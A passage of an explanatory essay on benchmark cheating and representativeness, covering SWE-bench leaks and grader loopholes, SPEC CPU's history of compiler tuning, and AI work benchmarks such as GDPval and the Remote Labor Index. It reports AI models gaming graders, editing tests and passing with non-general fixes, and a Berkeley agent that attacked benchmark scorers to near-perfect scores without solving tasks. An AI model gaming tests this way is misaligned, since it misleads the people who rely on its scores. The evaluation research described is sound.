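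At first the leak seems to have had little effect on scores. CAISI searched its records of five models attempting 498 SWE-bench Verified items with internet access. It found that OpenAI's o3 had passed two items after reading a later version of the code. Claude Opus 4 had looked at later changes in the version history, but not at the fix for the bug it was working on. The search may have missed some cases, so these counts are minimums.

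Newer models gained much more from such leaks on SWE-bench Pro, which had the same fault. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) cites a repair that turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 of its failures into passes. Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, compared scores with and without access to the history and the open internet, and found a small difference for an older model and large ones for newer models. Cursor has an interest in this result because it promotes its own private benchmark, but the repair of SWE-bench Pro also supports it. A leak that barely affects the scores of one generation of models can therefore distort those of the next, even if the test hasn't changed.

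Cutting off the internet makes the test less realistic, since programmers routinely look things up and install software packages. CAISI says in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that it will run coding tests entirely offline. For cybersecurity tests, where its records showed more legitimate uses of the internet, it will allow package installation and access to a list of approved sites.

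### Closing loopholes in the scorer

If the scorer has a weakness, a model can also pass an item without finding the answer or fixing the bug. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, call this grader gaming and distinguish it from looking up the solution. They count both as cheating because both exploit a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator implemented it. The definition applies whether or not the model broke a stated rule or understood that it was taking a shortcut, because the score is misleading in every case.

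In CAISI's records, OpenAI's o4-mini passed five of the 498 SWE-bench Verified items with code that satisfied the tests but clearly wouldn't have worked as a general fix. The other four models had no such cases, so the rate across all five was about 0.2% of attempts. The rate was at least 4.8% on CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, where models are supposed to exploit known security flaws. Several models produced the required effect on the target machine by means other than exploiting those flaws.

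All five models also edited tests on SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini on eight items and the others on one or two each. The edits had no effect because the scorer restores the original test files before running them.

Like Weicker's printed variables, this protection makes a shortcut useless without anyone having to detect it. Neither requires knowing which system will take the test, so both also work on systems that don't exist yet.

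But each measure blocks only one shortcut. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports on a study led by Hao Wang at the University of California, Berkeley. The team built an agent that attacked the scoring systems of eight benchmarks. Without solving a single task, it scored 100%, or very nearly, on six of them, about 98% on GAIA, a test for general AI assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, a test of using a desktop computer. The researchers attributed this to poor isolation between the agents and the systems that score them.

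*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), a follow-up study, tested whether such weaknesses can be repaired. It covers ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, and lists 219 separate flaws. On nine of the ten, simple attacks could pass almost every item. One round of patches stopped nearly all the original attacks. But after the researchers let their attacker search for new ones, the share of vulnerable items was down by more than half on only four benchmarks, and SWE-bench Verified was still highly vulnerable.

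The difference lay mostly in how the benchmarks were designed. If an agent can reach the program that scores it, a patch may block one kind of interference and leave others open. Weicker's rule about compiling Dhrystone's files separately had a similar problem. On the four benchmarks that better separated the agent from the scoring program, three rounds of attack and repair cut the vulnerable share to below 10%, and to zero on OSWorld and WebArena, a test of using websites. Zero means the attacker found nothing more, but the researchers used the same AI coding tool for attack and defence, so another attacker might still succeed.

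The Berkeley results show what an attack could achieve. They don't imply that published scores are mostly fake. The researchers told their agent to look for weaknesses, while CAISI's figures come from ordinary test runs, in which successful shortcuts were rare. But the models CAISI tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may well find more of these weaknesses without being told to look.

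Some loopholes are in individual items whose tests are too weak to reject a wrong fix. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 100 items from a version of SWE-bench Pro that had just been through 404 hours of repairs, and found that 23 still accepted a wrong fix. The researchers repaired all 23, which suggests that such loopholes are harder to find than to close. However, stricter tests may start to reject correct fixes, which is the fault that the human reviewers of SWE-bench had tried to remove.

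### Answers that a model has already learned

OpenAI also dropped SWE-bench Verified because models had learned some of its answers. It first noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that its engineers considered almost impossible. Those items are worth 6.2 percentage points on the 500-item test. One item requires a setting with a specific name that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the setting's name and roughly which version of the software introduced it.

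OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every item in the test. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns per item to draw out details that a model could have learned only in training. All three models reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some items. Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced details of both from an item's identification number alone.

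These examples show that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how much this raised their scores. An earlier check by the benchmark's own team gives some idea. SWE-bench (2025) compared the fixes that systems had submitted with the original ones. On SWE-bench Verified, on average 6.7% of a system's fixes, about 34 out of 500, contained the exact original code. Apart from one faulty submission, no system exceeded 13%.

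Exact matches are an imperfect sign of memorization. According to Brand and Denain, the easiest fixes change only five lines on average, and two programmers could easily write the same fix. A model that has memorized a fix can also write it differently. OpenAI concluded that gains on the test increasingly reflected how much of it a model had seen in training. OpenAI may be right, but its published examples can't establish this. The faulty items alone were reason enough to stop using the test to compare models that scored around 80%.

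The earlier repairs, deleting the version history and blocking the internet, remove answers from the test environment, but no edit to a test can remove answers a model has already learned. Compilers were easier to deal with because Weicker could edit Dhrystone to force them to do work they had skipped. Rewriting a SWE-bench item might make a memorised fix less useful, but in Singh's experiment with small programming tasks, part of the advantage survived such changes.

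Test makers can try to keep their tests out of future models' training data. OpenAI recommends putting test files behind a password and adding canary strings, unusual pieces of text that developers can search for to filter out a test. These measures would achieve little for SWE-bench, because the fixes are also in the projects' own repositories, which many developers use for training, and half of the items in SWE-bench Verified date from 2020 or earlier. Nearly half of the items come from a single project, the web framework Django.

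### Scores before and after a repair

GPT-4o's score doubled between SWE-bench and SWE-bench Verified although the model hadn't changed. A repaired test has a new scale, so scores from before and after the repair aren't comparable. Removing unfair items usually raises scores, while closing leaks and loopholes lowers them. If maintainers do both at once, the effects may partly cancel out and leave a deceptively stable average. No single correction can convert old scores into new ones, because closing a leak lowers the scores of only the models that benefited from it.

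In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the software and raised the limits it used for SWE-bench Verified, and models' scores rose significantly. It re-ran the most important models, and its default graph now leaves out all results from before the change. Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed".

Others have repaired tests themselves. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes shortcuts in all four of the agent benchmarks it used. The Laguna team removed the leaked version histories, offered its repairs to the benchmarks' maintainers, and published only the scores from the repaired versions. This makes the results more trustworthy, but it may put the team's models at a disadvantage against competitors that reported scores from the unrepaired tests under the same names.

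## Suites of larger real programs: SPEC

After Weicker's repairs, Dhrystone was still a small program that computed nothing useful. SPEC's founders started again with larger programs that people already used. Compilers could skip much less of the work in these programs, but on two of the first ten, vendors could still raise their scores by far more than they had sped up other software.

The computer makers Apollo, Hewlett-Packard, MIPS and Sun founded SPEC in October 1988 with the trade newspaper *E. E. Times*. At the time, vendors usually advertised speed in millions of instructions per second. Dixit's *Overview of the SPEC Benchmarks* likens comparing different kinds of processor by this measure to comparing Latin and Greek, because one machine's instruction may do much more work than another's. Vendors also rated machines against the VAX 11/780, but Case's *Updated SPEC Benchmarks Released*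 (1992) notes that nobody controlled which programs they used.

Dixit, who worked at IBM, thought the best benchmark was the user's own program. But users had thousands of programs, many of them proprietary, and moving them all to every machine would have taken far too long, so SPEC needed a small set to represent the rest.

### Choosing the programs

Mashey, one of SPEC's founders, later listed what a program needed to qualify:

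- It had to run on different processor designs and different versions of the Unix operating system.
- It had to run for at least 60 seconds on a VAX 11/780, so that testers could time it accurately, but not for so long that testing became impractical.
- A machine had to be able to check its output.
- It had to start out as a real program that did something, and it had to be representative of other programs in real use.
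- SPEC had to be free to distribute the code.
- It had to exercise the computer's memory and not fit in a very small cache.

Few programs met all of these requirements. One promising candidate, timberwolf, laid out the components of a chip. It was large, useful and easy to move between machines, but when SPEC's engineers ran it on about ten systems, they got two or three different layouts, all acceptable and about the same size. The program made some yes-or-no decisions that depended on the last digit of a calculation, which could differ between machines. The engineers couldn't make its output consistent, so they gave up on it.

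SPICE, a circuit simulator, caused a different problem. The founders all regarded it as a typical program for floating-point arithmetic (arithmetic on numbers with fractional parts). But their realistic test circuits ran too briefly, and almost all the others belonged to companies that wouldn't release them. One member offered a much longer run, and the others accepted it without checking what it did. It turned out to be almost entirely integer work, and Dixit puts floating-point arithmetic at about 4% of its run time. A real program can therefore be an unrealistic test if its input is unusual.

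The minimum run time also needed constant revision. Most machines in 1989 were 10 to 20 times as fast as the VAX, so they finished a 60-second VAX job in three to six seconds.

At five- or six-day "bench-a-thons", engineers from 10 to 15 member companies got the candidate programs running on everyone's machines. A program then needed a two-thirds majority in SPEC's steering committee, 30 to 60 days of further testing, and the approval of the whole membership. No member was neutral, since they all had products to sell, but a company pushing a program that unfairly favoured its own machines needed votes from its competitors.

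### Ten programs and one score

SPEC released its first suite in October 1989. The last column shows how long each program took on the VAX 11/780, the reference machine.

| Program | Type | What it does | VAX time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gcc | Integer | Compiles programs written in C | 1,482 |
| espresso | Integer | Simplifies logic circuits | 2,266 |
| li | Integer | Runs programs written in LISP | 6,206 |
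| eqntott | Integer | Turns logical equations into truth tables | 1,101 |
| spice2g6 | Floating-point | Simulates circuits | 23,951 |
| doduc | Floating-point | Simulates part of a nuclear reactor | 1,863 |
| nasa7 | Floating-point | Runs seven short numerical routines | 20,093 |
| matrix300 | Floating-point | Multiplies matrices | 4,525 |
| fpppp | Floating-point | Does calculations in quantum chemistry | 3,038 |
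| tomcatv | Floating-point | Generates grids around shapes such as wings | 2,649 |

In January 1992 SPEC replaced this suite with two larger ones and gave each its own score. SPECint92, the integer score, covered six programs. Four of them (espresso, li, eqntott and gcc) came from the first suite, though gcc now had a longer run. The other two were compress, which compresses files, and sc, a spreadsheet. The floating-point score, SPECfp92, covered 14 programs.

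A suite's score is the geometric mean of its programs' SPECratios. For $n$ programs with ratios $r_1$ to $r_n$, this is the $n$th root of their product:

$$G = (r_1 \times r_2 \times \cdots \times r_n)^{1/n}$$

SPEC chose this average partly because it gives every program the same weight, however long it runs. If SPEC had compared total run times instead, spice2g6 and nasa7 would have made up two-thirds of the VAX's total, and eqntott less than 2%.

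A geometric mean also dilutes the effect of any one program. Suppose a new compiler makes one program $s$ times as fast and leaves the others unchanged. One ratio in the product is now $s$ times as large, so the new score is

$$G' = (s \times r_1 \times r_2 \times \cdots \times r_n)^{1/n} = s^{1/n} \times G$$

Doubling the speed of one program therefore raises a suite's score by 12% if the suite has six programs, 7% if it has ten and 5% if it has 14. It would double the score of a benchmark with only one program, such as Dhrystone.

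Conversely, if one program alone raises the score by a factor of $g$, it must have become $g^n$ times as fast, so a fairly small rise in the score can come from a huge change in one program.

Halving the run time of the fastest program in a suite raises the score as much as halving that of the slowest. A compiler team that wants a higher score therefore has reason to work on whichever program is easiest to speed up, which in SPEC's first suite was matrix300.

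### How compilers defeated matrix300

Matrix300 only multiplied matrices. *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks*, a textbook supplement, reports that the program spent 99% of its time on one line of code. Its scores were unremarkable at first. *SPECmarks for RS/6000 systems* reproduces a SPEC report for an early IBM RS/6000 machine, in which matrix300 has a ratio of 17.2 and eight other programs have ratios from 14.5 to 42.8.

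SPEC had included matrix300 to exercise the computer's memory. Each matrix has 300 rows and 300 columns and takes up 720,000 bytes, at eight bytes per number. That was far too large for the 64-kilobyte data cache of the IBM POWERstation 550, a later machine in the same family. To get one number in the result, the program multiplies each of the 300 numbers in a row of one matrix by the matching number in a column of the other and adds the products. It uses each input number 300 times, but it handles so many others in between that the cache may have discarded the number before the program needs it again. The processor then has to wait for the much slower main memory.

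A technique called cache blocking avoids most of this waiting. The compiler rearranges the program to work on small squares of each matrix and do as much as possible with them before loading others. For example, three squares of 50 by 50 numbers take up 60,000 bytes, so all three fit in a 64-kilobyte cache. The processor can then use each number about 50 times per load. It still does 27 million multiplications for each pair of matrices, but it can do them much faster.

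On the POWERstation 550, a compiler with blocking made matrix300 more than nine times as fast and raised its ratio to 729.8. The other programs' ratios ranged from just over 30 to just over 140. Blocking also sped up nasa7, which includes matrix multiplication, but had essentially no effect on the other eight programs.

By the dilution rule, the ninefold gain on matrix300 alone raised the ten-program score by about 25% ($9^{1/10} \approx 1.25$). It raised the separate floating-point score, which covered only six programs, by about 44% ($9^{1/6} \approx 1.44$).

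Cache blocking was a legitimate optimization. Case describes it as an important advance that helps many programs, and Mashey calls it a fundamental improvement in compilers. Many vendors got it from KAP, a commercial tool that rearranges programs before compilation. Buyers who worked with large matrices gained real speed, but the score implied a large gain for everyone else too. Blocking also removed most of the memory traffic that SPEC wanted matrix300 to generate.

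The program had two other weaknesses. Its input data were constants in the source code, so an aggressive compiler could do most of the calculation in advance, much as it could with parts of Dhrystone. Its running time had also become too short, and some machines finished it in less than six seconds. SPEC dropped matrix300 from the 1992 suites and had all the remaining programs read their data from files, so that the data weren't available to a compiler in advance.

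The change lowered some machines' scores more than others. IBM's POWERstation 560 scored 40% lower on SPECfp92 than on the 1989 floating-point suite, while Sun's SPARCstation 2 scored 17% lower. SPEC had also added nine programs, so the removal of matrix300 can't account for the whole difference. But the IBM machine's integer score fell by only 4%, from 43.8 to 42.1, which suggests that the old floating-point suite had overstated its floating-point performance.

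### The routine at the centre of eqntott

Unlike matrix300, eqntott was a real application. It came from the University of California, Berkeley, and engineers used it to design circuits. It turns logical equations into truth tables, which show the output for each combination of inputs. According to SPEC's *EQNTOTT*, the program spends nearly 95% of its time sorting.

To sort rows, a program has to compare them in pairs many times. In eqntott a short routine, `cmppt`, does this. Weicker (1995), in *An Example of Benchmark Obsolescence*, reported that this routine alone took 79 to 85% of the run time. By then he was helping to run SPEC as the representative of the computer maker Siemens Nixdorf. In condensed form, with `row_a` and `row_b` standing for the two rows, the routine does this:

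```c
for (i = 0; i < ninputs; i++) {
    aa = row_a[i];              /* load one value from each row */
    bb = row_b[i];
    if (aa == 2) aa = 0;        /* treat 2 as 0 */
    if (bb == 2) bb = 0;
    if (aa != bb)
        return (aa < bb) ? -1 : 1;
}
return 0;                       /* the rows are equal */
```

The loop moves along the two rows until it finds a difference, then returns −1 or 1 to show which row comes first. If it finds none, it returns 0. Each pass loads two values and makes several decisions, all of which takes time. Decisions take time because a processor starts later instructions before finishing earlier ones and may have to discard that work if the program takes another path. The values are also only 16 bits long, while most processors of the time worked best with 32 bits.

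Weicker described three ways in which compiler developers had sped up this loop:

- Some compilers "unrolled" it, writing out its body several times in a row. This gives other optimizations a longer stretch of code to work on, and it helps most programs with loops.
- Some rearranged the decisions. One version inserted `if (aa == bb) continue;` straight after the two loads. If the values are equal at that point, they will still be equal after the program has changed any 2 to 0, so it can skip the remaining tests and move on.
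- Some loaded several values at once. A 32-bit load fetches two of them and a 64-bit load fetches four, so the processor needs fewer loads and can compare whole groups. If two groups match, all the pairs in them match. If they differ, the program still has to look at the individual values, because a 2 in one row and a 0 in the other count as equal.

*EQNTOTT Vectors of 16 bit Numbers* (Glew, 1995) gives an Intel insider's history of the grouped loads. The computer maker Digital used them first, for its Alpha processor, which had 64-bit registers and was especially slow at handling 16-bit values. Glew then wrote what he believed was Intel's first version.

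This raised Intel's SPECint92 scores by 15 to 18% according to Intel (1996), and by 20% according to Mashey. One program out of six has to run $1.2^6$ times as fast, or about three times, to raise the score by 20%. Intel's range implies a speed-up of 2.3 to 2.7 times. If `cmppt` took 80% of the run time, it had to become about six times as fast to make the whole program three times as fast.

A result that SPEC (1995) published for a 100 MHz Pentium shows how far eqntott stood out:

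| Program | Time (seconds) | SPECratio |
|---|---|---|
| compress | 36.8 | 75.3 |
| espresso | 24.5 | 92.7 |
| gcc | 55.3 | 98.7 |
| li | 43.5 | 142.8 |
| eqntott | 3.3 | 333.3 |
| sc | 12.6 | 359.5 |
| **SPECint92** | | **150.8** |

If eqntott's ratio had been the same as gcc's, the score would have been about 123 instead of 151. The spreadsheet's ratio was even higher. The spreadsheet program sent its display to a file, so vendors could speed it up by tuning the software that controlled the screen, and Mashey mentions that someone had "got clever" with it because SPEC didn't check enough of its output. If both programs had matched gcc's ratio, the score would have been about 99. Some of the two programs' lead may have been deserved, but it accounted for about a third of the published score.

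Intel's result was also wrong. In January 1996 the company announced that a bug in its test compiler had inflated SPECint92 scores by about 10%. That corresponds to a factor of about 1.8 on eqntott, so a correct version of the optimization would have made the program only about 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast. SPEC's output check missed the bug because it could detect skipped work only if the output changed. The compiler engineer Cliff Click explained, in a message that Mashey quotes, that the faulty code could leave the loop too early and still produce the right answer with SPEC's input. Mashey concluded that the input hadn't exercised the code enough.

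Glew defended the optimization as useful to any program that handles long lists of 8- or 16-bit values, and considered some of the earlier rearrangements of eqntott's decisions "a lot dirtier". Mashey had no objection to a general method but believed that compilers were recognizing eqntott's code very precisely. Click agreed that the general method was valuable but said it was hard to build, and that compilers usually applied the change only to code very close to eqntott's. Both sides could be right, since a sound technique becomes a narrow trick if the compiler uses it in only one place. Testing a compiler on near-copies of the routine could show whether it applied the method more widely, which vendors' scores on eqntott could not.

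### Why concentrated run time is a weakness

When SPEC kept eqntott in 1992, it knew that the program's run time was concentrated in a few lines, but thought that no optimization could trivialize it. Weicker concluded that programs with such "hot spots" are unsuitable as benchmarks, however useful they may be otherwise. Eqntott was a real program, but that did not protect it, because compiler developers needed to optimize only those few lines.

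The dilution rule helps to show how much this matters. If one routine takes a fraction $f$ of a program's run time, then even reducing its time to zero makes the program only $1/(1-f)$ times as fast. The most that work on this routine can add to the suite's score is therefore a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-f}\right)^{1/n}$$

The limit is a 31% rise for eqntott, with $f$ at 80% and six programs, and 58% for matrix300, with $f$ at 99% and ten programs. If eqntott's busiest routine had taken only 25% of the time, the limit would have been 5%, and a compiler team would have had to improve many parts of the program to gain more. Such broad improvements are also more likely to help other software.

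Realism still matters. The constants in matrix300's source code were an artificial weakness, and a more realistic SPICE run would have tested what the founders intended. Leaving out programs with hot spots also makes a suite somewhat less typical of real software, because many real programs have them. Case noted that the 1992 programs put little strain on the instruction cache, and thought this might mean either that their hot spots were too small or that real programs do spend most of their time in a small part of their code. Leaving out programs with hot spots is still reasonable when vendors compete on the score, because a typical program stops being informative once compiler teams have singled it out.

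### SPEC CPU 2026

SPEC still builds its suites from real applications but now uses far more of them. For SPEC CPU 2026, released in May, it considered more than 70 candidates and chose 38 (SPEC, 2026). A search program supplied 33 of the candidates, and SPEC used 24 of them. The committee includes competing chip makers such as AMD, Arm, Intel and NVIDIA.

The 38 applications make 52 benchmarks because 14 of them have two versions. One measures how quickly a machine finishes a single copy, and the other measures how much work it gets done with several copies running. SPEC divides the benchmarks into four suites of 12 to 14, and each suite has its own score. The applications include compilers, a database, a Python interpreter, a chess engine, and simulations of oceans, aircraft and nuclear reactors.

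The programs have also grown. The compiler gcc had 87,800 lines of code in the 1992 suite and has about 3.8 million in the new one. ServeTheHome puts the new suite's total at about 16.7 million lines, up from 7.1 million in the 2017 edition. Most of those 16.7 million lines are in two compilers and a fluid simulation. But size alone isn't a safeguard, because a program with millions of lines can still spend most of its running time in a few lines.

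SPEC says it gave the applications it kept from 2017 new inputs, newer source code or both. It dropped others because it couldn't update them or because they added little information. The paper *SPEC CPU2026* (2026) says that only nine of the 38 applications have names from the previous edition, and that the code of those nine is entirely new. SPEC's account is more plausible, since a new version of gcc presumably still contains a lot of old code. New inputs matter in either case, because the input partly determines which code a program spends its time running.

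The chess engine Stockfish illustrates this. jia.je's *SPEC CPU 2026 Workload Analysis (INT Rate)* (2026) measured where the integer programs spent their time on an Intel desktop processor. In one of Stockfish's three workloads, which evaluates chess positions with traditional rules, the busiest function took 19% of the time. In another, which uses a small neural network, a single function took about 81%, roughly the same share as `cmppt` took in eqntott. The third also uses the network, with similar results. Letting the compiler use all of the processor's instructions, including one suited to this kind of network, cut the program's total time from 196 to 105 seconds.

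SPEC has therefore not excluded all hot spots, but the larger suite limits their effect. Stockfish became almost 1.9 times as fast, which adds less than 5% to the score of a 14-program suite but would have added 11% with six programs. ServeTheHome found a similar case when it compared two versions of a compiler on an Intel system. Most of the integer programs hardly changed, but one that runs queries on encrypted data became almost 63% faster. By the dilution rule, that program alone raised the score by about 3.6%.

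Making real programs portable can also make them less like the originals. Stockfish's code uses an extension of its programming language that the gcc compiler handles efficiently. SPEC disabled the extension, and jia.je found that gcc then produced slower code for one frequent calculation. SPEC warns that its versions may perform differently from the programs people normally use.

### The buyer's own workload

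Like Dixit three decades earlier, SPEC tells buyers that the ideal test is their own application with their own data, and it doesn't claim that any standard benchmark can replace this. It recognizes that many buyers can't run such a test on every machine they are considering, because it may be too hard to isolate the part they want to measure or to remove confidential information. Another advantage of a buyer's own program is that vendors have little reason to tune a compiler to it unless the buyer is very large.

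For everyone else, the individual ratios are more useful than the overall score. The full Pentium result showed that the ratios for eqntott and the spreadsheet differed greatly from those for the other four programs. Mashey advised buyers to find the programs in the suite that best predicted the speed of their own programs and to ignore most of the rest.

Mashey also objected when people treated SPECint as another name for integer performance. Engineers at Silicon Graphics, where he then worked, had tested changes such as faster main memory and a second-level cache four times as large. These had little effect on the 1995 integer score, because SPEC's programs mostly fitted in the caches on the chip, but they could noticeably speed up larger programs. Mashey conceded that SPEC's programs, although they were real ones, didn't predict the speed of many applications very well.

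## AI tests built from paid and professional work

SPEC's founders built their suites from programs that people already used. In 2025, several AI testers similarly based their tests on work that professionals do for a living. These tests are better evidence of how well AI can do such work than school-style questions are. But they leave out much of the work that is hard to score, and being large or realistic doesn't protect them against leaked answers.

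### Where the tasks come from

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, the occupations chosen were those with the largest total wages, provided that at least 60% of their tasks were digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in all. In one task, a supervisor at a private investigation firm has to turn two field investigators' reports into a report on an insurance claim.

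The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, draws on past freelance work. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, recruited 358 freelancers on the platform Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They collected 550 projects this way and a few more from elsewhere, and kept 240 after review. Each comes with the brief, the input files and the work the freelancer delivered. The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $633. One project was to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features.

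In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) consider the RLI's tasks more realistic than GDPval's because the RLI's tasks are real commissions, while experts devised the tasks in GDPval.

METR designed its tasks by hand, and they relate to paid work only through how long they take a professional. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues combined two existing task sets with 66 new, shorter tasks and timed people who knew the field. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes the result as 170 tasks in software, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, chosen to indicate how well AI could help with AI research. The suite has since grown to 228 tasks.

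### Who decides what passes

For GDPval's 220 published tasks, a professional from the relevant occupation ranks unlabelled pieces of work. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which its work beats or ties with the human expert's. Patwardhan and colleagues collected three attempts per task from each model and had three people grade each attempt. Pairs of graders agreed 71% of the time. The comparison wasn't perfectly blind, since graders may have recognized a model by its style, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

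RLI evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. Three evaluators vote on each project, and the share of projects that pass is the automation rate. The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is likely when nearly every project fails. Two people who each accepted 3% of the work at random would also agree about 94% of the time. Follow-up checks provide better evidence of the evaluations' reliability. Mazeika and colleagues re-examined every success and found no wrongly rejected work in a sample of 50 projects.

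Human judges are expensive, so the RLI's makers tried to build an automated one. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that they tuned it until its overall pass rate on four older models matched the human figure of 3.3%. On two newer models it was far too generous:

| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
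| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

For example, on one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom, made with an image generator, alongside a crude 3D model that didn't match it. A judge can catch this only by opening and inspecting the 3D file. The automated judge still ranked the AI models in roughly the right order, so it could track relative progress.

METR scores every task automatically and converts the passes and failures into a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The usual method fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time $t$ and the model's horizon is $h$, the chance of success is

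$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the chance is one half. If $\beta$ were 1, a model with a two-hour horizon would pass 80% of half-hour tasks.

How much each task affects a time horizon estimate depends on the model. Tasks close to the model's horizon matter most, because a two-minute task provides little information about a model that can usually complete two-hour tasks. The estimate for a strong model therefore depends heavily on the longest tasks in the suite. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, found that the time a task takes humans was a good guide overall to its difficulty for AI, but that the relationship had a kink between two and 30 minutes.

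### Scores at launch and since

At GDPval's launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professionals in 47.6% of comparisons. By February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties.

The best system at the RLI's launch, an agent called Manus, completed 2.5% of projects, or six of the 240. By July 2026 Fable 5 had completed 15.8%, or 38. Some of that rise came from better conditions. In the first round, one of the main set-ups stopped after an hour by default. The later models had up to 24 hours, more professional software, and a second AI agent that criticized drafts until it approved them or the budget ran out. Because the conditions and the models changed together, we can't tell from the two scores how much each contributed.

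Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, compared with four minutes for GPT-4. They found that the longest horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

GDPval and the RLI appeared within weeks of each other, and both claimed to measure economically valuable work. GPT-5 scored 39.0% on GDPval, which is mostly research and writing, and 1.7% on the RLI, which is mostly design, video, audio and 3D modelling. "Real work" includes too many kinds of task for a single pass rate to describe how well a model does it.

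### A realistic network, but only one

The UK's AI Security Institute builds more realistic tests than any of these. Its cyber ranges are simulated computer networks for a model to attack. In December 2026 the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from its hardest range yet, Zero Energy, which imitates a company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Experts spent five months building it, according to Faisal's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

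The conditions favoured the attacking model. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on this network, so we can be 95% confident that its success rate there is at least 78%. A model with a lower rate would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding every time ($0.78^{12} \approx 0.05$). But more runs on the same network can't show how the model would do on others. Even if the institute had picked Zero Energy at random from all similar networks, success on it would show, with the same confidence, only that the model can break into at least 5% of them.

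Results from another evaluator suggest that the choice of target matters. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on its own scenarios. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* says the model found and exploited serious weaknesses in a range of systems but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. The two evaluators may well mean different things by "hardened", and a single scenario can't show which result is more typical.

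### What makes a mix representative

A test is representative if a system's score on it is close to the score the system would get on all the work the test stands for. A test can be unrepresentative because testers sampled the wrong population, gave its parts the wrong weights, or dropped tasks they couldn't score.

The RLI covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, out of 43 judged suitable for a test. It excludes work that needs a team or conversations with the client, work whose results take time to appear (such as improving a website's search ranking), and work that its evaluation website can't display (such as desktop software). An AI system that completed every RLI project might still be poor at all these kinds of work.

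Another exclusion probably lowers the score instead. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing and related categories because AI could already do many such projects, so including them would provide little information. That is sensible in a test meant to track progress, but it makes the automation rate a poor estimate of how much freelance work AI can do. If content writing made up 10% of the market and AI could do half of it, a system that scored 2.5% on everything else could do about 7% of the whole market.

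They also called the set "highly representative", partly because its projects take about as long on average as a random sample of Upwork jobs. But the Center for AI Safety later found that success on the RLI doesn't fall as human completion time rises, so matching the market on completion time doesn't ensure a match on difficulty for AI. Models can finish some digital art or coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but transcribing music, which is quick for a skilled person, is still too hard for them. The finding also means that METR's time horizons, which assume that longer tasks are harder, can't simply be extended from software to other work.

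GDPval leaves out physical work, tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge or private data, tasks that need proprietary software, and communication between people. Its instructions are also unusually complete. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out hints such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context. Mercor's APEX-Agents, which tests banking, consulting and law tasks, instead gives the model a cluttered set of files, including some from unrelated projects. But Mercor also used AI to make the tasks harder, and Brand and Burnham couldn't tell how much this made the tasks differ from ordinary work.

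The freelance market that the RLI samples can also change. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance services is shifting as AI use grows. Most of the RLI's projects date from the past few years, so its sample will gradually come to represent an older market.

### How weights can change the order

Even testers who agree on the tasks can disagree about how much each should count. Suppose a test covers bookkeeping and contract law, with the same number of tasks in each, and that clients spend three times as much on contract law:

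| Model | Bookkeeping | Contract law | Score with equal weights | Score weighted by spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 40% | 55% | 47.5% |
| B | 50% | 55% | 52.5% | 53.75% |

Model A wins if the two fields count equally, and model B wins if they count in proportion to spending. A leads as long as bookkeeping has more than about 43% of the weight. Equal weights suit someone comparing versatility across fields, while spending weights suit someone estimating how much spending AI could replace.

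In the RLI's launch results, Grok 4 and GPT-5 ranked differently on automation rate and dollars earned. Grok 4 had the higher automation rate, completing 2.1% of the projects (five) to GPT-5's 1.7% (four). But GPT-5 earned more, because clients had paid a total of $1,180 for its four projects and $858 for Grok 4's five. The models differed by only one project, so neither ranking is strong evidence of which is better.

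GDPval uses wages to choose occupations but gives each one the same number of tasks, so an occupation counts equally however many people work in it. It also reports separate results by sector and occupation, so readers can apply their own weights, much as Mashey advised buyers to look at the SPEC programs closest to their own.

### Why a leak is not diluted

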